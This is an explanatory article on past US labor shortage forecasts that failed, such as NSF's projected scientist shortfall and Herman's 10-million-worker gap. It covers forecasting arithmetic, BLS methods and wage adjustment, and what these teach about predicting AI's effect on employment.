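# Failed labor shortage forecasts and what they teach about predicting AI's effect on employment

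## How a labor shortage forecast is made

A labor shortage forecast is a prediction that an economy will need more workers than it will have. Official bodies, business groups, consultants and scholars in rich countries have published such forecasts for decades, usually citing low birth rates and the retirement of large generations. Many appeared in the United States around 2000, as the baby boomers (people born between 1946 and 1964) approached retirement. Most of the predicted shortages did not arrive on schedule. This record is relevant to predictions about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect employment, because some forecasts of mass job loss use similar arithmetic. The analyst estimates how much work people will still have to do, compares it with the number of people who want work, and reports a surplus of workers.

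### What counts as a shortage

Employers see a shortage when a job stays open because no suitable person applies at the wage they offer. Surveys of unfilled jobs measure this experience but do not record the pay offered, as the management scholar Peter Cappelli points out in *Will There Really Be a Labor Shortage?*, a chapter drawn from a 2003 study. Cappelli grants that a firm with a below-market budget has a real hiring problem, but he says this is not a labor shortage, or even necessarily a problem for public policy.

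When employers want more workers than are available, economists expect them to bid up wages. Higher wages attract more applicants and lead some employers to hire fewer people, until supply matches demand. This is why economists tend to avoid the words "shortage" and "surplus", as the Harvard labor economist Richard Freeman explained in a note in *Labor Market Imbalances* (2006). He used the words more loosely, to include wage swings that people could have avoided by better foreseeing changes in supply or demand. For most purposes, a labor shortage can be defined more simply as a situation in which employers cannot fill jobs at the going wage. It lasts only until wages or other conditions adjust.

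Telling a shortage from an ordinary tight market is harder in practice. Horrigan (2004), then an assistant commissioner at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), set out one test in *Employment projections to 2012*. If both pay and employment in an occupation keep rising, demand is probably growing faster than supply, and if vacancies persist even as wage offers rise, the occupation may have a true shortage. His example was registered nurses, whom people often described as scarce. Between 1994 and 2000 the number of full-time nurses grew by 8.9 percent, but their real wages fell by 0.2 percent while the real weekly wages of all US workers rose by 6.3 percent, so employers were evidently not bidding hard for nurses. After 2000, despite a recession, employment of nurses grew by 12.5 percent and their real wages by 5.9 percent, which suggested that hiring had become more difficult. Even then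 Horrigan could not say whether this was a shortage or a market balancing at a higher wage, because no national survey recorded how long jobs in each occupation stayed open or what employers offered to fill them.

### Projecting the supply of workers

Most long-range forecasts of a general shortage don't use this test, since nobody can observe future wage offers. They are instead gap forecasts, in which the forecaster projects the supply of workers and the need for workers separately and calls the difference a shortage or a surplus.

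Labor supply is easier to forecast than demand. The forecaster multiplies the projected population in each age group by that group's labor force participation rate, the share of its members who are working or looking for work. The BLS economist Toossi (2006) did this for the United States in *A new look at long-term labor force projections to 2050*. Her figures for 2030, grouped into three age bands, are as follows.

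| Age | Population, 2030 (millions) | Participation rate | Labor force (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 24 | 40.8 | 56.3% | 23.0 |
| 25 to 54 | 132.1 | 83.5% | 110.2 |
| 55 and older | 107.1 | 37.1% | 39.7 |
| All | 280.0 | 61.7% | 172.9 |

BLS itself works with much finer groups, 136 of them by age, sex, and race or ethnicity in the projections that Horrigan introduced.

Almost everyone who would be over 25 in 2030 was already alive when Toossi wrote, so births add little uncertainty to a forecast for that year. Immigration adds a lot, and she called it the most important and most uncertain of the population assumptions. Forecasters also have to judge how participation rates will change. Toossi projected the rate for each group to 2020, mainly from past behavior, then held those rates constant, so that the total changed only with the mix of the population. The previous long-run BLS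 projections had held rates constant from 2015.

As a result, the projected overall participation rate falls from 66.0 percent in 2005 to 61.7 percent in 2030, although Toossi expected participation to rise among people aged 25 to 54, 55 to 64, and 65 and over. Aging causes most of the decline, as people move into age groups with lower participation rates. A small error also matters most in the older groups. With 107 million people aged 55 or older, each percentage point of participation equals about 1.1 million workers.

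### Projecting the need for workers

For the other half, the forecaster chooses a level of gross domestic product (GDP, the total output of the economy) for the target year and divides it by the expected output per worker. GDP is the number of workers times output per worker, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates.

Freeman used this identity to reconstruct the shortage claims of the early 2000s, which he thought were mistaken. From 1980 to 2005, US GDP grew by 3.1 percent a year. Labor supply growth accounted for 1.4 points of that, and growth in labor productivity, or output per worker, for the other 1.7. Official projections showed labor force growth falling by half, to 0.7 percent a year. If productivity kept growing at 1.7 percent, GDP could grow by only 2.4 percent a year. Freeman calculated that keeping GDP growth at 3.1 percent until 2030 would require 30 million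 more workers than BLS had projected for that year.

The calculation is easy to reproduce roughly. The labor force in 2005 was 149.3 million. Twenty-five years of growth at 1.4 percent would bring it to 211.4 million, and 25 years at 0.7 percent to 177.8 million, which leaves a gap of 33.6 million. Freeman's figure of 30 million is lower, probably because he used less rounded data for GDP and employment. Using Toossi's 172.9 million instead of 177.8 million widens the gap to about 38 million. The same method can therefore produce a shortage of 30, 34 or 38 million workers, depending on small differences in the inputs.

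The choice of GDP target matters far more. The table below holds labor force growth at 0.7 percent and varies the other two assumptions.

| Target for GDP growth | Growth in output per worker | Labor growth needed | Workers needed in 2030 (millions) | "Shortage" (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 211.4 | 33.6 |
| 3.1% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 196.3 | 18.5 |
| 2.7% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 191.5 | 13.7 |
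| 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 177.8 | 0 |
| 3.1% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 177.8 | 0 |

The population is the same in every row. The 33.6 million shortage comes from assuming that the past growth rate of 3.1 percent continues. That rate already includes the old labor force growth of 1.4 percent, the remainder after subtracting 1.7 percent for productivity. The "need" for workers therefore grows at the labor force's past rate, and the shortage is the difference between that rate and the new one, compounded over 25 years.

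Productivity, like GDP growth, changes over time. Cappelli notes that the US economy had grown roughly eightfold since the end of the Second World War while its workforce had only doubled. If output per worker had not risen, the country would have needed four times as many workers as it had.

Freeman objected mainly to using GDP growth as a policy target. A rich country can raise its GDP by admitting more immigrants, but a much larger workforce would, in his view, lower GDP per person and real wages. He preferred to judge an economy by output per person or per hour worked. In the abstract of a companion paper, *Is A Great Labor Shortage Coming?* (2006), he listed the GDP growth target among the flaws of the analysis. His own numbers support him. At 1.7 percent growth a year, output per worker would be about 52 percent higher in 2030 than in 2005 without any of the 30 million extra workers.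 A smaller share of adults would be working, which reduces the gain, but on Toossi's participation rates output per adult would still rise by around 42 percent.

Public pensions and health insurance for the old do become harder to sustain as the ratio of nonworkers to workers rises, as Josh Bivens notes in the Economic Policy Institute's *The U.S.-Born labor force will shrink over the next decade*. Bivens also uses the same identity to solve for productivity instead of workers. The Trump administration's budget office forecast GDP growth of 2.89 percent a year for 2026 to 2035, against 1.83 percent from the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Bivens took CBO's labor force as given and calculated that productivity would have to grow 2.34 percent a year to meet the higher target, or 2.92 percent with no net immigration. It has grown an average of 1.66 percent a year since 1969. A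 forecaster who assumed that average would continue could have reported a shortage of millions of workers. Bivens's version seems more useful because it leaves readers room to doubt the target.

### Subtracting people from jobs

Some analysts used a cruder method that needs no GDP target of its own. BLS regularly projects the number of jobs and the size of the labor force ten years ahead, and these analysts subtracted the projected labor force from the projected jobs. For 2012, BLS projected 165.3 million jobs and a labor force of 162.3 million. Horrigan wrote that the 3.0 million difference was "absolutely not" a shortage of workers.

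His first reason is that one person can hold two jobs, so an economy can have more jobs than workers without a labor shortage. The figures also come from different surveys. BLS projects industry employment largely from a survey of employers, which counts jobs on payrolls, and the labor force from a survey of households, which counts people. The same set of projections included an unemployment rate of 5.2 percent in 2012. In a labor force of 162.3 million, that is about 8.4 million unemployed people in the year of the supposed shortage.

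The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) assumes that labor supply and demand will balance in the target year, so its projections could not have shown a general shortage even if one had been coming. Its *Employment Projections Methods Overview* describes the procedure. BLS first projects the labor force, then feeds it into a model of the whole economy built to reach full employment in the target year. The model yields GDP, from which BLS works out how much each industry must produce and how many hours and jobs that production takes. GDP therefore depends on the number of workers, whereas in a gap forecast the forecaster sets GDP first and then calculates that there are too few workers to produce it. Because the balance is assumed, it is not evidence that employers will find the people they want, and Horrigan expected hiring difficulties in particular occupations.

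Recent Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) releases show how unreliable it is to forecast a shortage by subtracting the projected labor force from projected jobs. *Employment Projections — 2024−2034* (2025) projected 175.2 million jobs for 2034, and *Labor supply and factors affecting productivity* (2025) projected a labor force of 173.5 million, an apparent shortage of 1.7 million workers. A year later, *Employment Projections* (2026) projected 176.2 million jobs for 2035. The matching BLS labor force figure is 176.3 million, so the shortage had become a surplus of about 0.1 million. BLS had already warned against the comparison in *Frequently Asked Questions*, last modified in April 2009, and its current *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* still refers readers to Horrigan's article.

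### What the arithmetic holds still

Horrigan also listed ways employers cope when workers are hard to find. They can change their technology or the amount of equipment per worker, reorganize work and redefine jobs, offer flexible hours or locations, and require overtime or extra shifts. They can also use temporary agency staff, self-employed contractors, immigrants, or workers in other countries. BLS does not explicitly model these choices, but its projections reflect some of their effects indirectly. The population projections include an allowance for immigration, the industry trends that BLS extends reflect past offshoring, and the agency considers each industry's wages when it estimates hours of work. However, BLS bases its labor force projections on population and participation trends. They do not account for scarcity raising pay, which in turn brings more people into work.

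Each response on the list is an adjustment channel, a way in which people, firms or governments react to scarce or surplus labor and so shrink the gap. Horrigan was writing about employers. Workers and governments react as well, and a simple gap forecast leaves all of these reactions out, except where past trends happen to contain them. The main channels are:

- Wages: employers raise pay, which attracts applicants and discourages some hiring.
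- Retirement: older people stay in work longer, by choice or because pension rules change.
- Training and choice of occupation: students and workers move toward fields that pay better, and employers train people they would once have turned away.
- Migration and offshoring: workers arrive from abroad, or firms move the work to employees or contractors in another country.
- Demand and productivity: firms get more output from each worker, and customers buy less of what has become expensive.

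## Forecasts that failed, and what happened instead

Between 1987 and 2010, American analysts issued four well-known warnings of labor shortages. None of the warnings gave these adjustments a large role in closing the gap, and the four went wrong in different ways.

### The missing scientists

In 1984 the White House science office asked the National Science Foundation (NSF) to analyze the supply of scientists and engineers and the demand for them. NSF's policy analysts, under Peter House, responded in April 1987 with *The Science and Engineering Pipeline*, which projected a cumulative "shortfall" of 692,000 bachelor's degrees in the natural sciences and engineering between 1985 and 2010. A later version gave 675,000, the figure people usually quoted.

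House explained the method to Mervis in *Analysts Debunk Idea Of Scientist Shortage, Citing Defects In Current Economic Models*. The share of Americans who earned degrees in these fields had barely moved in three decades, while the college-age population had been falling since the mid-1980s and would keep falling for about ten years, so the number of degrees would fall too. Erich Bloch, then NSF's director, made the same argument in a statement to a Senate committee, which Marr transcribed in *Supplement to Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s*. Bloch said that even if colleges went on attracting students at the 1983 rate, the decline in 22-year-olds would mean nearly 700,000 fewer degrees over twenty years.

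This arithmetic did not include an estimate of how many scientists and engineers employers would want. Wells, who testified to Congress for its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported in *NSF Review* (1992) that NSF used "shortfall" for the difference between a historical or expected number and the actual or adjusted one. Some people around the project saw this problem early. On an October 1985 paper about doctorates, someone noted that a shortage "depends on demand as well as supply". Myles Boylan, in a draft from the same period, pointed out that new graduates made up less than 8 percent of the supply of scientists and engineers in 1982. Trained people also moved in and out of these occupations, and more of them probably came back when demand grew quickly. The number of new degrees was therefore a weak measure even of supply.

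The projected shortfall grew by more than a third in two years as it spread, and a drop in degrees came to be reported as a lack of working scientists. Marr reproduces a table from the hearing record that traces the number from an NSF working draft to a local newspaper. The draft projected a shortfall of 540,000 people with bachelor's degrees by 2000. In 1988 a congressional task force wrote of up to 560,000 missing "science and engineering professionals" by 2010, and the *Chronicle of Higher Education* changed the date to 2000. The Women's College Coalition took its figure from the *Chronicle* without naming a source, but gave it as 750,000. In 1990 a Maryland newspaper reported a "shortage" of 750,000 scientists and engineers.

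A House subcommittee under Howard Wolpe, a Michigan Democrat, held a hearing on the study on April 8, 1992. Experts told the subcommittee that the shortage, which should have begun in the late 1980s, "has never materialized" and that many fields had a surplus of trained workers. *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (West, 1992) reports that their main criticism was that the analysts had used a period of peak supply, 1984 to 1986, as a guide to future demand. House replied that he had described a hypothetical situation and had never meant to forecast supply and demand. Under questioning, he conceded that he had boasted in a book he co-wrote about how widely government, universities and the press had accepted the study's assumptions. Walter Massey, who had succeeded Bloch, agreed that others had used the projection "well beyond its limited utility".

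NSF had told the subcommittee that nine people reviewed the study, seven of them from outside the agency. GAO staff contacted all nine, and Wells testified that eight had given no formal comments and the ninth could not remember. NSF officials then said that by "review" they had meant "professional interaction". The internal review followed NSF's rules, but the agency's public affairs director had refused to let the study go out as an official NSF report, and it carried a disclaimer. Better review might have exposed the missing demand estimate sooner. Richard Ellis of the American Association of Engineering Societies testified that many experts had presumed the findings had no merit, which helps explain why so few objected in public.

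The 1992 hearing took place long before the target year of 2010, but later evidence supported the same conclusion. In 2006, the trade magazine Workforce reported that a 2004 report co-written by Donna Fossum, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had found no sign of a shortage of scientific and technical workers since 1990.

### Ten million missing workers

The consultant Roger Herman subtracted BLS's projected labor force from its projected number of jobs, which BLS warns against, and put the result on the jacket of a book, *Impending Crisis: Too Many Jobs, Too Few People* (2003). Herman (2004), in *Strategic Planning for the Impending Labor Shortage*, repeated the calculation to the nearest thousand. BLS had projected 167,754,000 jobs and a labor force of 157,721,000 for 2010, so he concluded that the country would be 10,033,000 workers short.

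Herman's chart also applied the subtraction to earlier years. It showed 7.6 million more people than jobs in 1980 and 4.7 million more jobs than people in 2000, which he read as a growing crisis. But unemployment was 4.0 percent in 2000, or about 5.6 million people in a labor force of 140.9 million. His method therefore found a large shortage in a year when more people were looking for work than the 4.7 million workers it counted as missing. BLS had also assumed 4.0 percent unemployment for 2010, or about 6.3 million people.

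Journalists soon treated the result as official. *How Big A Shortage?* (McClenahen, 2003) attributed the 10.03 million to BLS itself, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Labor shortage ahead?* described the shortfall as "government-projected". Carl Van Horn, a workforce researcher at Rutgers University, told McClenahen that the shortage of skilled workers could be 6.5 million, 8 million or 12 million, depending on GDP growth, but he still thought the forecast pointed in the right direction.

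By 2006 the difference between the two BLS projections, now for 2014, had shrunk to 2.4 million. Norm Saunders, who coordinated research for the BLS projections, told Workforce that he did not expect a general shortage. He thought wages would rise wherever workers were scarce and draw in others. Herman conceded that he had compared "apples and oranges" but insisted that a shortage of skilled workers was coming, whether it was 8, 10 or 14 million.

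The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had expected about 22 million more jobs in 2010 than in 2000, but its *Evaluation of BLS employment, labor force and macroeconomic projections* (2015) shows that employment fell. The labor force, at about 154 million, was also smaller than projected because the participation rate was 64.7 percent rather than 67.5 percent, though a larger population than expected made up part of the difference. With the actual figures, Herman's own subtraction gives at least 8 million more people than jobs, close to the reverse of the forecast shortage. BLS overestimated the labor force by about 4 million and the number of jobs by more than 22 million, so even a valid comparison of the two projections would have overestimated demand for workers.

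### The Employment Policy Foundation

The Employment Policy Foundation (EPF), a research organization in Washington, used the same BLS projections but predicted a smaller shortage. The labor force might fall more than 4.8 million workers short by 2010, according to its analysis in HispanicAd's *Significant Job Growth By 2010* (2001). EPF's president, Ed Potter, thought BLS was usually too cautious because its 1989 forecast of employment in 2000 had been 7 percent too low. BLS's forecast of employment in 2010 turned out to be far too high.

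Potter also said that over the next 30 years the country would have to add 58 million workers "to maintain its global prominence", and he expected it to fall about 35 million short. Freeman reconstructed this kind of target-based forecast.

EPF expected some adjustment. HispanicAd's *America's Future Labor & Skills Shortage* (2001) lists the consequences the foundation feared, and two of them are forms of adjustment. Employers would raise average wages by 13.9 to 20.9 percent, and some would move operations to countries with cheaper labor. EPF counted the first as inflation and the second as the loss of American industry. Both can hurt people, but both also shrink the shortage, so an analyst who expects them should not keep reporting the full 35 million. The predicted wage increase is also modest, at 0.4 to 0.6 percent a year over 30 years.

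In 2004, Janemarie Mulvey of the foundation and Stephen Nyce of the consultancy Watson Wyatt forecast a US shortage of 18.1 million workers in 2020 if current trends continued. Nyce defended the forecast to the recruiting site ERE using the same growth identity as Freeman. The consultancy BCG projected a US surplus of 17.1 to 22 million people for the same year. The two forecasts differ by 35 to 40 million workers.

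The pandemic makes 2020 a poor year for judging either forecast. In 2019 unemployment averaged 3.7 percent, or about 6 million people, far below BCG's surplus. An economy short 18 million workers is also unlikely to have had 6 million people looking for jobs. EPF's 30-year forecast does not end until about 2031.

### Three million missing graduates

In June 2010 Anthony Carnevale, Nicole Smith and Jeff Strohl of Georgetown University forecast that employers would need 22 million new workers with college degrees by 2018 and that the country would fall short by 3 million, or 300,000 graduates a year (Georgetown University Center on Education and the Workforce, *New Jobs Forecast Predicts Millions of Workers at Risk*, 2010). *Demand for educated workers could outstrip supply by 2018* (eCampus News, 2010) gives the expected supply as about 19 million.

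*Help Wanted* (Carnevale, Smith and Strohl, 2010) argued that BLS, which assigns each occupation one typical education requirement, badly understated the need for education. According to the report, the 1998 BLS forecast underpredicted the number of workers in 2008 with at least an associate's degree (usually two years of college) by 19 million, or 47 percent. The report's own method overpredicted the number by about 2 million, or 4 percent. That is a good result for a ten-year projection, but the error was two-thirds as large as the shortage the report went on to forecast, and an overprediction of this kind would inflate a forecast shortage.

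In *College Labor Shortages in 2018?* (2010), Paul Harrington and Andrew Sum, labor economists at Northeastern University, objected to how the Georgetown team defined demand. They wrote that the team counted every employed graduate as a worker whose job needed a degree. About a quarter of bartenders had degrees, so the Georgetown count treated a quarter of bartending jobs as requiring one. Harrington and Sum called such workers "malemployed", meaning that their jobs do not use what they learned in college. As evidence, they cited pay data showing that bachelor's graduates in college-level occupations earned 88 percent more than high school graduates, while those in other occupations earned only 15 percent more. For associate's degrees, the premiums were 60 and 10 percent.

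David Neumark, Hans Johnson and Marisol Cuellar Mejia drew a different lesson from similar evidence in *Future Skill Shortages in the U.S. Economy?* (2011). They estimated how earnings rose with education within each of 22 broad occupational groups. In every group but one, workers with more education than BLS thought necessary still earned more for it. The three economists reasoned that employers would not pay extra unless those workers produced more, so they sided with Georgetown on measuring demand by the education that workers actually have. Harrington and Sum saw a 15 percent premium as a sign of waste because it was so much smaller than 88 percent, whereas Neumark and colleagues took any premium above zero as a sign that employers had some use for the degree.

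Yet Neumark and colleagues projected no large shortage by 2018. They started with the BLS occupational projections, adjusted for people with two jobs, and assumed that education levels within each occupation would keep rising as they had since 2000. When they projected the population's education in the same way, supply roughly kept pace with demand. After allowing for normal unemployment, they estimated a shortage of almost 800,000 workers with an associate's degree or higher, about a quarter of the Georgetown figure.

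Neumark and colleagues acknowledged that their answer was also fragile. They used one formula for people under 30 and another for older adults. Moving the dividing line to 35 added 2.1 million educated workers, and moving it to 40 added 3.4 million, enough to turn a shortage into a surplus. This one technical choice had about as large an effect as a predicted gap of 3 million. The model also projected a substantial shortage if young adults stopped becoming better educated. Neumark and colleagues thought shortages were more likely by 2030, once the whole baby boom had retired.

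The Georgetown forecast is hard to check by its own measure. If demand means the number of graduates in work, then measured demand in 2018 could not exceed the number of graduates available, and the measure could not show a shortage. Unemployment averaged 3.9 percent that year, so employers had to compete for workers of all kinds, but that isn't evidence of a shortage specific to graduates. Graduates' pay relative to other workers' would be a better test. The Georgetown center issued its next forecast before 2018, predicting a shortage of 5 million workers with enough education or training by 2020, according to the Center for Jobs.

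### The labor force of 2012

The Bureau of Labor Statistics overestimated the size of the labor force in its projection for 2012, which Horrigan had warned readers not to use as evidence of a shortage. The age groups in the bureau's *Labor Force Projections Evaluation* add up to a projected labor force of 162.3 million and an actual one of 155.0 million. The labor force grew by 7 percent over the decade instead of the projected 12 percent. The projection therefore does not support the explanation that forecasters underestimated supply because people worked longer or entered the labor market when employers needed them.

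Unemployment averaged 8.1 percent, compared with the 5.2 percent BLS had assumed, even though the labor force was 7.3 million smaller than expected, which should have made workers scarce.

| 2012 | Projected | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor force (millions) | 162.3 | 155.0 | −7.3 |
| Unemployment rate | 5.2% | 8.1% | +2.9 points |
| Unemployed people (millions) | 8.4 | 12.6 | +4.1 |
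| Employed people (millions) | 153.8 | 142.4 | −11.4 |

The number of people in work was 11.4 million below the projection, so demand had fallen short by more than supply. The two are not independent. The adult population was within one percent of the projection, so nearly all of the missing 7.3 million came from lower participation, and BLS puts this down partly to the recession that began in December 2007. Some people had stopped looking for work because there was little to find. (Older age groups were the exception, with more workers than BLS had projected.)

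The failed forecasts are therefore good evidence that projections of labor demand are unreliable, but much weaker evidence that higher wages, training or later retirement would have closed a gap of 10 million. The recession removed the gap before these adjustments had to close it.

The year 2007 is a fairer test than a recession year, since unemployment was 4.6 percent and the oldest boomers were just past 60. The Congressional Research Service report *Retiring Baby-Boomers = A Labor Shortage?* (2008) described that labor market as tight and expected more competition for staff in health care and education, but it considered an actual shortage of workers unlikely in the long run.

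### How fair the sample is

These four forecasts were chosen because they failed, so they cannot show how often such forecasts fail. A fairer sample would also include forecasts of shortages that did occur and forecasts of too few jobs.

The clearest general shortage of recent decades came in 2021 and 2022. Lightcast's *Fighting the Demographic Drought* reports that employers had more than 11 million unfilled jobs in January 2022. Pay for production workers grew 1.9 percent a year on average from 2012 to 2019, then 6.0 percent in 2021 and 6.7 percent in 2022, according to BLS data presented by NRC Health. Over the same periods, pay growth for transport and warehouse workers rose from 3.4 percent to 6.6 and 8.5 percent. This fits Horrigan's test for a shortage, which is that vacancies persist while pay rises.

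Lightcast, which sells labor market data, blamed the hiring difficulties on retiring baby boomers and falling labor force participation. Aging probably did contribute, but the timing followed the pandemic and the sudden recovery from it, which nobody forecasting shortages for 2010, 2018 or 2020 had in mind. In October 2021, when hiring was most difficult, *The Biggest Future Employment Crisis*, from the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), repeated the familiar comparison of 11.9 million new jobs with 8.9 million new entrants to the labor force. Readers had good reason to believe it that autumn, but the subtraction was no more valid than it had been in 2003, and people who forecast a shortage for every year will be right in some years.

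Shortages in particular occupations have been more common than economy-wide ones, and the failure of economy-wide forecasts is little guide to whether such shortages will occur. In 2006 American hospitals had 118,000 vacancies for registered nurses, and Workforce also reported unfilled jobs among pharmacists, physical therapists and skilled machinists. Licenses and long training slow entry into such work. Even so, Baker Hughes, an oil services company whose US staff were largely boomers, was meeting its hiring targets and had few retirements.

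The sample should also include forecasts of a labor surplus. In June 2011 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, said the United States would return to full employment by 2020 only under its most optimistic scenario. *The coming jobs crisis* (Barr, 2011) reports that McKinsey also expected a shortage of some workers. The country reached 5 percent unemployment, McKinsey's definition of full employment, in late 2015. For 2030, BCG projected a US surplus of at least 7.4 million people. The recruiting firm Korn Ferry, quoted by NRC Health, said the deficit could exceed 6 million, so at least one of the two forecasts will be wrong.

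### Warnings that people acted on

A shortage forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it. Students choose the scarce field, governments pay for more places to study it, and the shortage never comes. If this had happened often, the forecasters would deserve more credit than their record suggests.

NSF's warning came too late to prevent the shortage it predicted for the late 1980s. A student who entered college in autumn 1987, after reading about the study, would have graduated in 1991 at the earliest. The shortage should have started before then, and in 1992 many fields already had a surplus. The warning may have affected policy later, including immigration policy.

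People did not avert the predicted shortage of 10 million workers by responding to the forecast. If they had responded, more of them would have joined the labor force, but fewer did. Employers were also slow to respond. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2008 that companies could be expected to adapt to slower labor force growth, but that few seemed to have begun.

Georgetown's warning came eight years before its target date, which left students time to finish a degree, so the warning itself could have increased the supply of graduates. But that effect isn't needed to explain the outcome, because Neumark and colleagues found that supply would be nearly sufficient just by extending the trends from 2000 to 2008, before the warning.

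A better example of a forecast that failed because people changed their behavior comes from the 1980s, when analysts predicted that colleges would run out of students. Harrington and Sum recall that the number of high school graduates did fall as projected. Enrollment rose anyway, because the growing pay advantage of a degree drew in more school leavers and adult women, whether or not they had heard the forecast.

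### Who gained from the alarm

Many of the people who spread these forecasts had something to gain. According to Mervis's *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage*, Wolpe told the 1992 hearing that Bloch's wish for a larger education budget had helped drive NSF's miscalculation, and advocates used the figures to argue for more federal spending on science education and research. Higher pay for scientists was a less welcome remedy. In Marr's transcription, someone wrote on a December 1988 memo from House to NSF's deputy director that raising salaries was "not a useful policy option".

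Herman advised companies on how to keep their staff, and his 2004 article ends with advice to focus on that. Workforce found that sellers of recruiting software made the coming "war for talent" part of their pitch. Business groups warned of shortages while Congress was under pressure to admit more foreign workers. The Lumina, Gates and Ford foundations funded Georgetown's work on expanding college education.

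An interest in the result is a reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't prove the forecast wrong. The Gates Foundation also helped pay for the projections by Neumark and colleagues, who found no large shortage. A more telling sign is how an analyst responds when someone points out an error. Herman kept his conclusion after giving up the comparison it was based on.

### The other side, and the sceptics

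Cappelli saw no long-term labor shortage ahead, but Mike Losey predicted one in *The future of human resource management*, a book he co-edited (Losey, Meisinger and Ulrich, 2005). The editors had invited the disagreement. In the introduction to *Understanding and Managing People*, they advised managers to watch which side's assumptions came true, since only one theory would prevail in the end.

Herman gave ERE several better arguments for a shortage than his subtraction. Some companies had been disappointed by offshoring and were bringing work back. Immigration had become harder after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Boomers would work longer than their parents, but by some estimates participation in certain older age groups would have to rise by 90 to 120 percent to make a real difference. These are fair doubts about the size of each adjustment, but the pessimists' case was weak because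 it took the need for workers as given. The Congressional Research Service noted that they also usually compared the 76 million boomers with only the 45 million people born just after them, leaving out the 72 million members of the "echo boom" who had begun entering the workforce in the 1990s.

By 2012 the sceptics had clearly been right on the main question, though not for all the reasons they gave. Cappelli, like Herman, overestimated the supply of labor. He printed the same BLS projection that Herman used, a labor force of 157.7 million in 2010, and expected growth through 2014 to be slightly faster than in the 1990s. Instead, growth slowed from 1.3 percent a year in the 1990s to 0.8 percent in the following decade. His argument about demand held up much better. He pointed to European countries that had high unemployment despite shrinking labor supplies, and wrote that nothing in American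 demographics guaranteed a tight labor market. The years after 2008 supported him, and the tight market of 2021 and 2022 does not refute him, since the pandemic explains much of its timing.

Freeman's calculation runs to 2030, so any judgment of it is provisional. He was right to distrust the GDP target, but he used a projection that the labor force would grow 0.7 percent a year, and from 2005 to 2012 it grew about 0.5 percent a year.

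## Wages

Gap forecasts leave out pay, the first of the adjustment channels. A shortfall of workers should raise pay, and higher pay should then shrink the shortfall. How far pay has to rise depends on how strongly people respond to it. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity, such as the number of people offering to work, when another, such as the wage, changes by one percent.

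### How far pay has to move

Suppose that at current pay the supply of workers falls 5 percent short of what employers want. Suppose also that a 1 percent raise brings in 0.3 percent more workers (a supply elasticity of 0.3) and leads employers to want 0.5 percent fewer (a demand elasticity of 0.5). Each 1 percent raise then closes 0.8 points of the gap, so pay has to rise by 5 divided by 0.8, or about 6 percent. For a small shortfall g, the general formula is:

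wage rise ≈ g ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

After the raise, employers can fill every vacancy, but they have about 3.1 percent fewer workers than they first wanted. Extra workers close only 1.9 points of the gap, and employers close the rest by hiring fewer people. A gap can therefore disappear without the economy getting as many workers as the forecaster said it needed.

The elasticities here are illustrative, and the estimated pay increase is sensitive to them. The same shortfall raises pay by 12.5 percent with values of 0.1 and 0.3, but by only 3.3 percent with 0.5 and 1.0.

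The formula also gives a sense of scale for the shortages forecast for 2030. The calculation based on 3.1 percent GDP growth left 33.6 million jobs unfilled, or 16 percent of the workers "needed". To close that gap with elasticities of 0.3 and 0.5, pay would have to be about 24 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, which is an extra 0.9 percent a year over 25 years. (The simple formula gives 20 percent, because it is accurate only for small gaps.) The upper end of the wage increase that the Employment Policy Foundation predicted was nearly that large.

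The same formula applies if AI reduces demand for workers. Suppose employers want 10 percent fewer workers at current pay. If wages adjust freely, they fall by 10 divided by 0.8, or 12.5 percent. Lower pay leads employers to keep some of the people they would have let go, and employment falls by only 3.75 percent. If wages do not change, employment falls by the full 10 percent.

| How far pay adjusts | Change in pay | Change in employment | Out of work but willing to work at the new pay |
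|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | −12.5% | −3.75% | 0 |
| Halfway | −6.25% | −6.9% | 5% of the original workforce |
| Not at all | 0 | −10% | 10% of the original workforce |

In the top row, people stop working because the lower pay is no longer worth it to them. Official statistics would mostly count them as outside the labor force, so unemployment could stay low while everyone who works for a living became poorer.

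Employers rarely cut the salaries of people they already employ, which makes the lower rows more likely at first. Inflation reduces the real value of those salaries, but slowly. If prices rise 3 percent a year, a frozen salary takes about four and a half years to lose 12.5 percent of its value. Employers who are short of staff face no such obstacle to raising pay, so a surplus of workers may last longer than a shortage of the same size. In some cases no wage cut would bring the jobs back, such as when a machine does the work for less than a person could live on.

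### What pay reveals about a shortage

In the 1950s, many Americans believed the country was short of engineers. The economists David Blank and George Stigler reasoned that a real shortage would raise engineers' earnings relative to those of other occupations that require similar training, so pay could be used to check whether there was one.

According to the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, Blank and Stigler found that engineers' salaries had fallen since 1939 relative to the earnings of doctors, dentists, lawyers and manufacturing workers. The number of engineers had still grown very fast. Blank and Stigler's *The Supply of Engineers* (1957) noted that the profession had also raised the educational level of its entrants while its pay fell relative to that of the working population. This suggests that supply had grown faster than demand. Alarm about a shortage still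 grew after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?* (1958) observed that the warnings continued during a recession in which some engineers had lost their jobs.

The wage test can also support a claim of shortage. According to *What Shortages?* in Issues in Science and Technology, the information technology industry began to warn of "talent shortages" after the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s drove its salaries up steeply. The complaint had some basis in those years. A decade or so later, a presidential council called for 10,000 more engineering graduates a year, although engineers' salaries were flattening in all but a few fields.

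Kenneth Arrow and William Capron pointed out in 1959 that rising pay does not always end a shortage quickly. Employers take time to notice that their offers are too low, and raising pay for new hires often means raising it for current staff. If demand keeps growing in the meantime, pay rises every year and vacancies remain. They called this a "dynamic shortage".

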